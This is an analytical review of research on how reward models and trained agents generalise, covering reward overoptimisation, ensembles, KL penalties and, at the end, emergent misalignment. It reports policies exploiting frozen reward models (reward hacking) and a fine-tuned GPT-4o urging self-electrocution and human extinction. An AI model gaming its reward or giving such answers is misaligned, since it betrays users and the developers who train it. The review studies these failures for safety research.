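In the simulation, each stage without a distractor changes the latent variables by the smallest amount that makes the new goal fully valued, and leaves variables the new goal doesn't involve unchanged. If an agent trains on a red cross and then on a blue ring, with the saliencies from the example, the second stage gives blue a value of 1 and the ring shape a value of 4. Red and the cross shape keep their values, so the agent is equally attracted to both objects.

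When the two goals share a feature, the agent already places some value on the second goal before training on it begins. An agent trained on a red cross values a red ring at 1, so the second stage only has to add 4. That stage divides the 4 between red and the ring shape in the ratio 1 to 4.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross shape | Value of ring shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 1 | 4 | 0 |
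| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

Training on the red cross first strengthens red and inhibits the ring shape, which reaches 3.2 instead of 4. The predicted values after both stages are 5.8 for a red cross and 5 for a red ring, so the agent should go to the cross about 69 per cent of the time when both are present. This is even though the agent has just trained on the red ring, so no object could be closer to the latest data by any measure. The order-blind version would predict an even split.

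The real agents showed the same patterns as the calculation. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still had a strong preference for blue things and diamonds compared with one trained only on the cross. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross, and its preference for red grew. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, the order of the goals made a large difference only when the goals shared a feature.

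Psychologists call this kind of inhibition blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later appears together with the tone, because the food is no longer a surprise. Brown and Young point out that their method closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which explains blocking in this way. In the simulation, the factor 1 − τ·v(g) produces blocking by reducing the effect of training as the goal gets closer to its full value.

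So distance from the most recent training data can't be enough to predict a goal. Two agents with the same second stage of training can make different choices on the same test because of what they learned first. Something similar may happen in language models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and found that later harmful fine-tuning eroded those traits less. The parallel is loose because these are broad traits, with no list of features to compare.

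### How far the method might extend

All the agents had the same type of convolutional network, the same training algorithm and the same kind of maze, and none had more than two stages of training. Convolutional networks have a known bias towards shape, so the particular saliencies may not carry over to other networks. The method could be refitted to those networks, but finding the new similarities would require observing some agents first.

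Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. In the colour experiments by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, changing the seed alone could change which object an agent preferred, so some of the differences that Brown and Young attribute to training history may be due to chance. Brown and Young argue that their many overlapping training histories serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This is a reasonable defence of the averages, such as the greater influence of shape, but a weaker defence of predictions about a single agent.

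Assuming that an object's value is the sum of its features' values increases the error. When Brown and Young choose the best feature values for each agent, the error is 0.125, compared with 0.092 when every object has its own score. Agents must therefore respond to some combinations of features in ways that no sum can capture. The increase in error would presumably be larger for goals with more structure, such as "open a chest only if you have a key".

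The order-blind version does almost as well as the full method on held-out histories of the usual mix (0.155 against 0.153), which is another reason for caution. Brown and Young conclude that order explains only a small part of the variation in preferences and that their method may not describe the effects of order correctly. The evidence that earlier training matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence for their account of how one stage affects the next.

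Researchers have also begun to model how reinforcement learning changes the traits of language models. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, can track traits in small language models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

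Applying latent policy gradients to such models would require a list of the features that might become goals. In the maze, the experimenters had that list because they drew the objects. Such a list can be hard to write even for a simple game. The coin agent had learned to move right, which isn't a feature of any object, so a list of colours and shapes would have left out the goal it pursued.

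## Reward models on unfamiliar prompts and responses

An unintended goal is easier to detect in a reward model than in a game-playing agent, because a tester can compare the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Predicting such a goal is no easier, though, because nobody can list every feature of a text that might affect its score.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network on pairs of responses that people have compared. If the responses *a* and *b* to a prompt *x* have the scores r(x,a) and r(x,b), the probability that a person prefers *a* follows the formula that Brown and Young used for an agent's choice between two objects, known as the Bradley–Terry formula:

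P = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x,a) − r(x,b)]))

Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by reducing the average of −ln P. Suppose people preferred *a*. If *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

Accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, and guessing gives 50 per cent. A reward model that gets half the pairs right may have no relevant skill left, whereas one that gets only 10 per cent right is consistently applying the wrong criterion. The first case resembles capability failure, and the second resembles goal misgeneralisation. If the effect of training only faded with distance, the accuracy of a model whose last layer started with random weights should drift towards 50 per cent on average rather than fall far below it.

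### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

A reward model can be given a new kind of prompt, a new kind of response, or both. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested these cases separately on a model that scores summaries. The model was trained on English data, so they translated the prompts (which contain the text to summarise), the summaries, or both into French, German and Spanish. The table gives averages over the three languages. Calibration error is the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

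| Prompt | Summary | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translation either happens or doesn't, so these figures can't show whether accuracy falls smoothly. LeVine and colleagues therefore also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with increasing probability. Accuracy fell as more words were changed, and translation had roughly the same effect as a 15 per cent chance of changing each word. They fitted no curve to the decline, so the test supports the claim that accuracy falls with distance but doesn't establish the shape of the fall. When most of the words are random, it's unclear what accuracy means, because people might no longer prefer the summary they originally chose.

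As the summaries got worse, the reward model's accuracy at first fell faster than its confidence. Its confidence fell to match only when the summaries were badly garbled, so the model was most overconfident about responses that were only slightly unfamiliar.

Completely random prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. This robustness is partly bad news, because the model was probably judging many summaries by qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as fluency. It couldn't have checked those summaries against unreadable text.

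*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that penalises this habit. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and a set of prompts, with each response the best answer to at least one prompt. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a chatty one suits a workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time, so it would get 50 per cent of pairs right and pick the best of the four 25 per cent of the time. The best of 24 reward models scored 70 per cent on pairs and 49 per cent on picking the best response.

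### The GENIES experiments

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tests whether reward models generalise beyond the requests that people can judge. It introduces 69 distribution shifts, each with one kind of instruction for training and another for testing. Most are "extreme" shifts, which change the subject, difficulty, language or format. The others are "probing" shifts, which test for a specific mistake, such as making the same logical slips as people or disobeying an instruction in return for a reward.

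The main model was LLaMA-30B, a language model from 2023, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. It often did well on the extreme shifts. After training on Python programming, it ranked 84 per cent of answers about US history correctly. After training on easy Raven's matrices (puzzles about completing a pattern), it scored about 75 per cent on much harder ones.

The probing shifts gave much worse results. The table includes pairings with a training set from an extreme shift and a test set from a probing one.

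| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python programming | US history | 84% |
| Python programming | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% |
| Python programming | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% |
| Raven's matrices | Sycophancy (pandering to the user) | 94% |
| Raven's matrices | Problems with a tempting wrong answer | 13% |

The base model had the necessary knowledge, since it scored at least 93 per cent on each of the four probing test sets when fine-tuned directly on them. It is hard to think of a measure of distance that would put pattern puzzles close to tests of sycophancy but far from problems with a tempting wrong answer.

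Clymer and colleagues then selected 15 difficult shifts as a benchmark and compared several ways of training the reward model. Mass Mean Shift did best on average. It takes the network's average activations for good responses, subtracts the average for bad ones, and ranks new responses by how well they line up with the resulting direction. Even this method was close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. The researchers chose the 15 partly because ordinary fine-tuning did poorly on them, so this failure rate isn't typical.

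LoRA averaged 94 per cent on data like its training data, compared with 86 per cent for Mass Mean Shift, but generalised less well across the 15 shifts. These fine-tuning methods changed rank on new data, unlike the image classifiers in *Accuracy on the Line*, which usually kept their ranking.

### Why conflicting cues explain the failures better

One of the 15 shifts comes close to a controlled test of distance against conflicting cues. The better response to each request was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in testing. The requests came from the same collection, and both sets contained short and long responses, so the two sets would be close by most measures of distance between inputs. Yet the published scores imply that the LoRA model ranked nearly every test pair the wrong way round. It had learned to score shorter responses higher, which gave the correct ranking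 for every training pair.

Moving from Python to US history changes the subject completely, but most cues still agree, since the correct answer is still the more helpful one and usually the more natural text. When a science question asks for a wrong answer, following the instruction conflicts with being accurate. A single measure of overall distance increases with the change of subject but may not reflect this conflict at all.

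Clymer and colleagues sorted the shifts by judgement and did not measure how far apart the datasets were, so distance might still predict how reward models generalise. Some representation might place requests for wrong answers far from ordinary programming tasks. But to choose that representation in advance, a developer would have to suspect that obeying an instruction could mean giving an inaccurate answer. The same difficulty arises with the position of the coin in CoinRun.

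Perplexity did partly predict the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Clymer and colleagues compared the model with a rule that picks whichever response has the higher probability under the original language model. Across the 69 shifts, the rule's accuracy correlated at 0.7 with the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model agreed with the rule on 70 per cent of test pairs, slightly more often than it picked the response that followed the instruction (66 per cent).

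Perplexity can count as a distance from the text on which the language model first trained, but this finding doesn't clearly support the distance hypothesis. The rule compares the two responses with each other and doesn't depend on how unusual the pair is as a whole. This is closer to having a separate gradient for each cue and comparing their heights. It is also unclear why the correlation exists. If the model had learned probability as a shortcut, it should have relied on probability more when the shortcut worked well in training, but this was only weakly true (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may pick up features common in ordinary text more easily, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

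A few training examples that separate the cues can be enough to change the result. For many of the shifts, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples of the kind used in the test changed the outcome completely, much as a few levels with a moved coin did in CoinRun. But the preference for short responses persisted even when 10 per cent of the examples contradicted it.

Smaller models' accuracy also helped predict that of larger ones. Across the 69 shifts, LLaMA-13B's accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with LLaMA-30B's, and a 3-billion-parameter model's had a correlation of 0.74 with LLaMA-30B's. A developer could therefore test a suspected conflict on a smaller model before training the large one, though these models are all within a factor of ten in size.

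### Scores from representations and from token probabilities

A reward model with its own scoring layer is called explicit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without that layer and trains the language model itself on the comparisons. The language model then acts as an implicit reward model, with the score

r(x,y) = β · ln[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response *y*, π₀(y|x) is its probability before training, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1 and training makes a response 100 times as probable, its score is 0.46.

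The two kinds can share the same starting model, data and loss, yet they generalise differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, explain this by working out how one small training step changes the score of a new response. They assume that training changes only the last layer. For an explicit model, the change is

Δr = η · (1 − P) · h(new)·[h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

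where h is a response's representation, η is the step size and P is the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded preference. The new response gains if its representation lines up better with the preferred response than with the rejected one. This is gradient similarity for a single layer, and the words themselves matter only through the representation.

The same formula implies that the model learns less from subtle distinctions. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) reports that pairs with similar representations produce smaller updates than pairs with very different ones, even when the model's predictions are equally wrong. Pairing a correct solution with one that has a single wrong step may therefore change the model little, even though the model needs to learn that difference.

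An implicit model depends on the particular tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts. Suppose every response is one token long and the training data prefer "Yes" to "No". Training raises the network's output for "Yes" and lowers it for "No". The probabilities must add up to 1, so those of all the other tokens change by the same factor. "Sure" and "Nope" both start with a score of zero, and their scores stay equal however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on unseen one-token responses therefore stays at 50 per cent, whatever the representations look like. An explicit model can rank "Sure" above "Nope" if its representations group "Sure" with "Yes" and "Nope" with "No".

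With longer responses, an implicit model can do worse than chance. Making one phrase more probable takes probability away from others that would fit in the same place, often including its paraphrases. To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained small models to prefer agreement. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models still got 100 per cent right, while the implicit models got about 2 per cent.

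They then trained both kinds on real preference data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback contains general chat responses, and RewardMATH contains solutions to maths problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
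| RewardMATH | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other maths responses | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit models did better on reworded chat than on maths and code, while the implicit models did better on maths and code. Differences in difficulty between the test sets would not alone explain this reversal. No distance computed only from the texts could predict both results, because both kinds of model had the same training and test data. The distance would also have to take into account how each model computes its score.

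Implicit models can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this with a puzzle in which a good response lists a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models recognised correct routes in 99.3 per cent of new pairs but could not produce any. This is evidence against a popular alternative explanation, that implicit models struggle because they have to learn to do both.

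Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already found the gap, though without this explanation, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They compared the two kinds of model on chat, summaries and answers to questions. Both were about equally accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the explicit models were more accurate in more than 90 per cent of the comparisons, and Lin and colleagues report that the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3 per cent on average and by 7 per cent at most. The implicit models also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, so their advantage on maths and code doesn't extend to every change of subject. On RMGAP, an explicit model scored 62.7 per cent on pairs and a DPO model with the same backbone scored 55.4 per cent.

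### Recent tests with known training data

RMGAP compares reward models that different teams trained on different data, so it can't isolate the effect of distance from that data. Models trained on identical data could still perform differently. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found large differences in performance after changing only the language model that training started from.

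In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models on labels from smaller ones, using one dataset at a time, and tested them on other datasets meant to capture the same quality, such as helpfulness. One large model was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than its small teacher on the training dataset, 4.7 points more accurate on a second dataset and 2.6 points less accurate on a third. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labelling methods, so the result doesn't identify which difference mattered. That model was trained with a penalty for moving its representations away from those of the original language model. The penalty generally improved the balance between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data, but it didn't guarantee success on every dataset.

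The clearest sign that generalisation fades with distance from the training data comes from *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026). They took an explicit reward model that always preferred sound advice to harmful advice in their tests, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 pairs of responses in which the harmful advice was labelled as better. The pairs were all medical in one version and all financial in another. In a control version, both responses gave sound medical advice and the model learned to prefer the politer one. The table shows how often each version preferred the harmful response.

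| Test prompts | Harmful medical training | Harmful financial training | Politeness training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same domain as training | 99% | 100% | 22% |
| Seven other kinds of advice | 86% | 97% | 8% |
| Eight open-ended questions | 17% | 37% | 0.1% |

The similarity-decay law predicts this order if open-ended questions (such as what the model would do as ruler of the world) are further from medical advice than legal or career advice is. Puri and Prakash grouped the prompts by topic, so ranking them by distance is a matter of judgement. The financial version was more likely to prefer harm on a question about making a quick buck than on one about having a single wish, while the medical version showed the opposite pattern, which also fits the law.

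Other results depend more on the test topic than on its distance from the training topic. After either kind of harmful training, the model always preferred harmful advice about home safety and preferred it least often about relationships. The original model had favoured sound advice least strongly on home safety and most strongly on relationships, so its earlier training may explain these extremes.

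Puri and Prakash also trained language models with DPO on the same pairs. The Llama version's preference for harmful responses rose from 25 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent, a smaller rise than in the reward models. The comparison is rough because they measured this preference by the probability of each response, not by the DPO score. Still, it suggests that because explicit reward models generalise better, they can also spread a harmful preference further.

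Harmful training reduced the angle between the reward model's representations of sound and harmful responses from about 28 degrees to 3.5. Politeness training reduced it to about 4 degrees, but the resulting model still preferred the sound response in more than 90 per cent of pairs. The two models' preferences differed because, after harmful training, the representations of harmful responses lined up more closely with the scoring layer's weights than those of sound responses did.

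## Reward models under optimisation

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on Atari games that took a reward model from a successful training run and froze it, so that it received no further training. A new agent was then trained from scratch to maximise the reward model's output. The score from the reward model kept rising while the real game score fell sharply.

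*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with reward models trained on comparisons between clips of play lasting about 1.7 seconds. In most of the nine games, the learned rewards agreed reasonably well with the true ones on the play of successfully trained agents. But in three games, new agents trained on a frozen reward model did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning, because the new agents found behaviour that the frozen model overrated. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only when annotators had stopped comparing clips. Until then, annotators could mark down an exploit once the agent used it often.

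### Errors that optimisation selects

A reward model will score some translated summaries too high and others too low. A policy trained on those scores learns to produce the kind that score too high.

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This reward model ranks 75 per cent of random pairs correctly. The highest-scoring of 100 random responses has an average score of about 3.55, half of which is error. The same reward model therefore has an average error of 0 on random responses and about 1.77 on responses selected this way.

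Optimisation still helps in this example, because the winner's true quality also averages 1.77. More generally, if the errors are independent of quality, picking the highest score does at least as well on average as picking at random, since being better never lowers a response's chance of winning. The average result can be worse than the starting policy's only if the errors favour bad responses. The earlier reward models with 50 per cent and 10 per cent accuracy differed in a similar way.

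*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) suggests how such errors arise. A reward model can learn to score responses by their length, as happened in the GENIES experiments. If longer answers were better in its training data, a policy trained on its scores may keep writing longer answers after the extra length stops helping. Overoptimisation occurs when true quality falls while the reward model's score still rises.

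### The overoptimisation laws

Measuring true quality with human raters at every stage of optimisation would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled pairs of responses written by the policy, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold reward.

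They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gold reward R, measured from the starting policy's average, follows

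R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-*n* sampling

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The term with *a* gives the initial gain, and the term with *b* eventually reverses it.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

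If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-*n* sampling, the peak is at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats. The divergence for best-of-*n* is log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 4 nats at about 147 samples.

| Samples | Divergence (nats) | *d* | Gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
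| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The decline is slow in best-of-*n* sampling because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on divergence, and its peak is harder to predict. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, but if *b* is really 0.45, it is at 11.5. The same 10 per cent error in *b* would move the peak in the best-of-*n* example only from 4 to 4.9 nats.

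The best evidence for the best-of-*n* law is that Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score. The reinforcement-learning law can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimisation, and *b* fell smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, but it affected *a* and *b* less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak, although Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

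### What later work adds

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and a stand-in for human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends them to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and measures quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement-learning law fitted well, but a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* law, had a similar error. The rise and fall in quality is therefore better established than the exact formula.

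Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address the irregular effect of data. They model the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. In that model, a policy with a divergence of K nats, trained on M comparisons, can gain at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true rewards and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The highest of N normal draws is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and selecting it costs roughly log N nats, which explains why the gain rises with √K. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, further divergence can't raise this limit. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence.

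Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For their smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in the peak gold reward, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0 per cent, so this result doesn't show which formula is right. For two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the statistical tests favoured the square root. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their law with human preferences. They also haven't tested it with policies that are updated by training, since they only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy.

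### Distance from the starting policy and from the data

In these laws, *d* measures the policy's distance from the starting policy. It can stand in for distance from the reward model's data only if the starting policy, or one very like it, produced that data. The laws show similarity decay, with the reward model becoming less reliable as the policy moves away from that data, only when this condition holds. Gao and colleagues met it because their proxies learned from the policy's own responses, and Aouad and colleagues met it because all their responses came from the same fixed policy.

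If the reward model was trained on text other than the starting policy's responses, those responses may be far from its training data even though *d* is zero. Optimisation could then bring responses closer to that data as *d* grows. *d* depends only on the two policies, so replacing the reward model with one trained on completely different data would not change it.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as reward models to judge which of two stories was better. The judges learned from stories that people had posted on Reddit, labelled by a larger gold judge, but then had to compare stories written by a policy. "Thinking" judges, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, were more accurate on the human stories at every size. Yet policies trained with judges that gave only a verdict were better in seven of eight matched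 comparisons.

When the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the thinking judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961. This is a reason to be wary of choosing a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test set. It doesn't show that reasoning makes judges easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The gold judge was answer-only too, so it might share errors with the answer-only judges. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

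Developers can also move the data to the policy by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate the possible benefit by assuming that *a* and *b* stay the same each time and that the distances add up. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k) · [a − b·log(d/k)] = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.72, one round gives 1.36 and four rounds give about 3.24. These values are calculated rather than experimental, but they agree with the Atari finding that exploitation persisted only when feedback stopped.

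### "Pessimism's Paradox"

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy is less safe to optimise when it stays close to well-supported behaviour, although in theory it should be safer because the reward model was trained on similar responses. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with DPO, using three values of the constant β, where higher values are meant to keep the model closer to its starting point. They then optimised each version against the average score of three small reward models and measured true performance by accuracy on school maths problems.

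From the lowest β to the highest, the responses moved slightly closer to the centroid of the reward models' training data (cosine distance fell from 0.175 to 0.163), but the reward models disagreed more (the standard deviation of their scores rose from 1.80 to 2.09). The damage measure, which adds up the periods when the reward score had grown proportionally more than accuracy, rose from 31 to 146.

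Sahoo and colleagues report rank correlations of 1 or −1 for these trends. Each correlation uses only three values of β, with one policy model and one type of reward model. Three results can be ordered in only six ways, two of which give a perfect correlation, so an unrelated measure would appear perfectly correlated a third of the time.

The explanation has problems too:

- Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β makes responses less varied, but the entropy of the three policies was nearly the same (0.81 to 0.82). The proof in their appendix also implies that entropy rises with β, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support.
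- β also set the strength of a KL penalty in the later optimisation stage, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the earlier training.
- The gap between reward and accuracy was negative for most of the run, which by their own definition means that accuracy had grown proportionally more than the reward score. At one point it reached about −3 million, probably because the formula divided by a starting accuracy close to zero.

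The study is therefore weak evidence that conservative training causes reward hacking. It is more useful as a counterexample, because being closer to the centroid did not make the reward models agree more. This counterexample is also limited, because the difference in distance was small and the distance measure can miss gaps in the data.

### What ensembles achieve

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Developers can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three are limits or approximations of one formula, −β·log E[e^(−r/β)], where E averages over the possible scores *r* and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

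Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 2, 2 and −1, and give another 0.5 each. The first response has the higher average, 1 compared with 0.5. With β = 1, the formula gives the first response a score of about 0 and the second 0.5, so the policy learns to prefer the response on which the models agree. When β is very large, the formula gives a score close to the average, and when β is very small, it gives one close to the lowest score.

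Averaging helps only with errors that the models don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the variance of the average error of J models as

σ²·[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

where σ² is the variance of one model's error and ρ is the average correlation between errors. If ρ is 0.5, five models reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and no number of models is worth more than two.

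They also prove that if the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, the ensemble overrates the response it selects from K candidates by at most √(2v·log K) on average, where *v* is the variance of the error averaged across the models. With σ = 1 and 1,000 candidates, this limit is 3.7 for one model, 2.9 for five models with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.7 for five independent models. The limit keeps rising as K grows, so an ensemble delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

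Disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores are the same as if long answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that errors common to all the reward models survived in the ensemble, and that models which already differed before fine-tuning made better ensembles. Disagreement has also been a poor guide to where more data is needed. In the Atari work, using it to choose clips for annotation was no better than choosing at random, and Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving found the same for language reward models.

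### What KL penalties achieve

A KL penalty reduces the reward by β times the divergence, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. For a given divergence, it raised the proxy's score but not the gold reward, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early prevents overoptimisation only if developers know roughly where the gold reward peaks, and they can't learn this from the proxy's score because it keeps rising after that point.

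The penalty also protects less against large errors in the reward model than against small ones. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·e^(r/β), where π₀(y|x) is the response's probability under the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain bad response once in a million times, and all other responses score 0. If the reward model gives the bad response a score of 5β, the optimised policy writes it about once in 7,000 times, but at a score of 20β it writes it more than 99 per cent of the time.

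KL divergence also isn't comparable between training methods. At the same divergence, reinforcement learning had improved the gold reward less than best-of-*n* sampling, and had also overoptimised less. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that don't affect the reward, while a very small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalises responses that are far from the starting policy's responses in the reward model's representation, using a form of Mahalanobis distance. This ignores changes that the reward model doesn't represent, but the starting policy's responses may not resemble the reward model's training data.

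## Fine-tuned language models: does harmful behaviour fade with distance?

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, only on examples of insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment and have since produced it in many models with other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice.

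The result is compatible with the similarity-decay law if the effect of training declines slowly with distance. It looked like a counterexample because training on requests to complete Python functions changed the answers to questions about making money, which have almost nothing in common with those requests. Testing the law requires comparing many prompts at different distances from the training data, and the original test had only eight questions.

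Emergent misalignment differs from goal misgeneralisation in that the training examples are harmful. It is still relevant to the distance hypothesis, because the model remains capable while its behaviour changes in ways that don't appear in its training data.

### Distance from the harmful examples

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* covers 12 model-dataset pairs. The six models have 14 to 32 billion parameters, and the four datasets contain insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

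The researchers needed test prompts that could draw a harmful answer. They took 2,000 random prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with language models, and told a small model to answer them as an evil assistant. Another language model scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the 822 prompts whose answers scored above 50.

Before any fine-tuning, they ran each model on the training prompts and averaged its middle-layer activations to get a centroid. They calculated the cosine distance from each test prompt to that centroid. After fine-tuning, they rated the harmfulness of the model's answers, sorted the test prompts by distance into bins of up to 20, and compared the average rating of each bin.

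The models' answers became less harmful with distance from the training data in all 12 settings, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the same models before fine-tuning, the average was −0.07, so prompts near the training data did not already draw more harmful answers.

### How much the correlation establishes

Averaging over bins makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. Suppose harmfulness depends linearly on distance and all other variation is independent noise. The average linear correlation between bins, −0.72, would then correspond to only about −0.22 between individual prompts, and distance would explain about 5 per cent of the variance. Distance may therefore help rank groups of prompts but be poor at identifying which prompts will draw a harmful answer. The binning didn't create the correlation, though, since the researchers binned the original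 models' answers in the same way.

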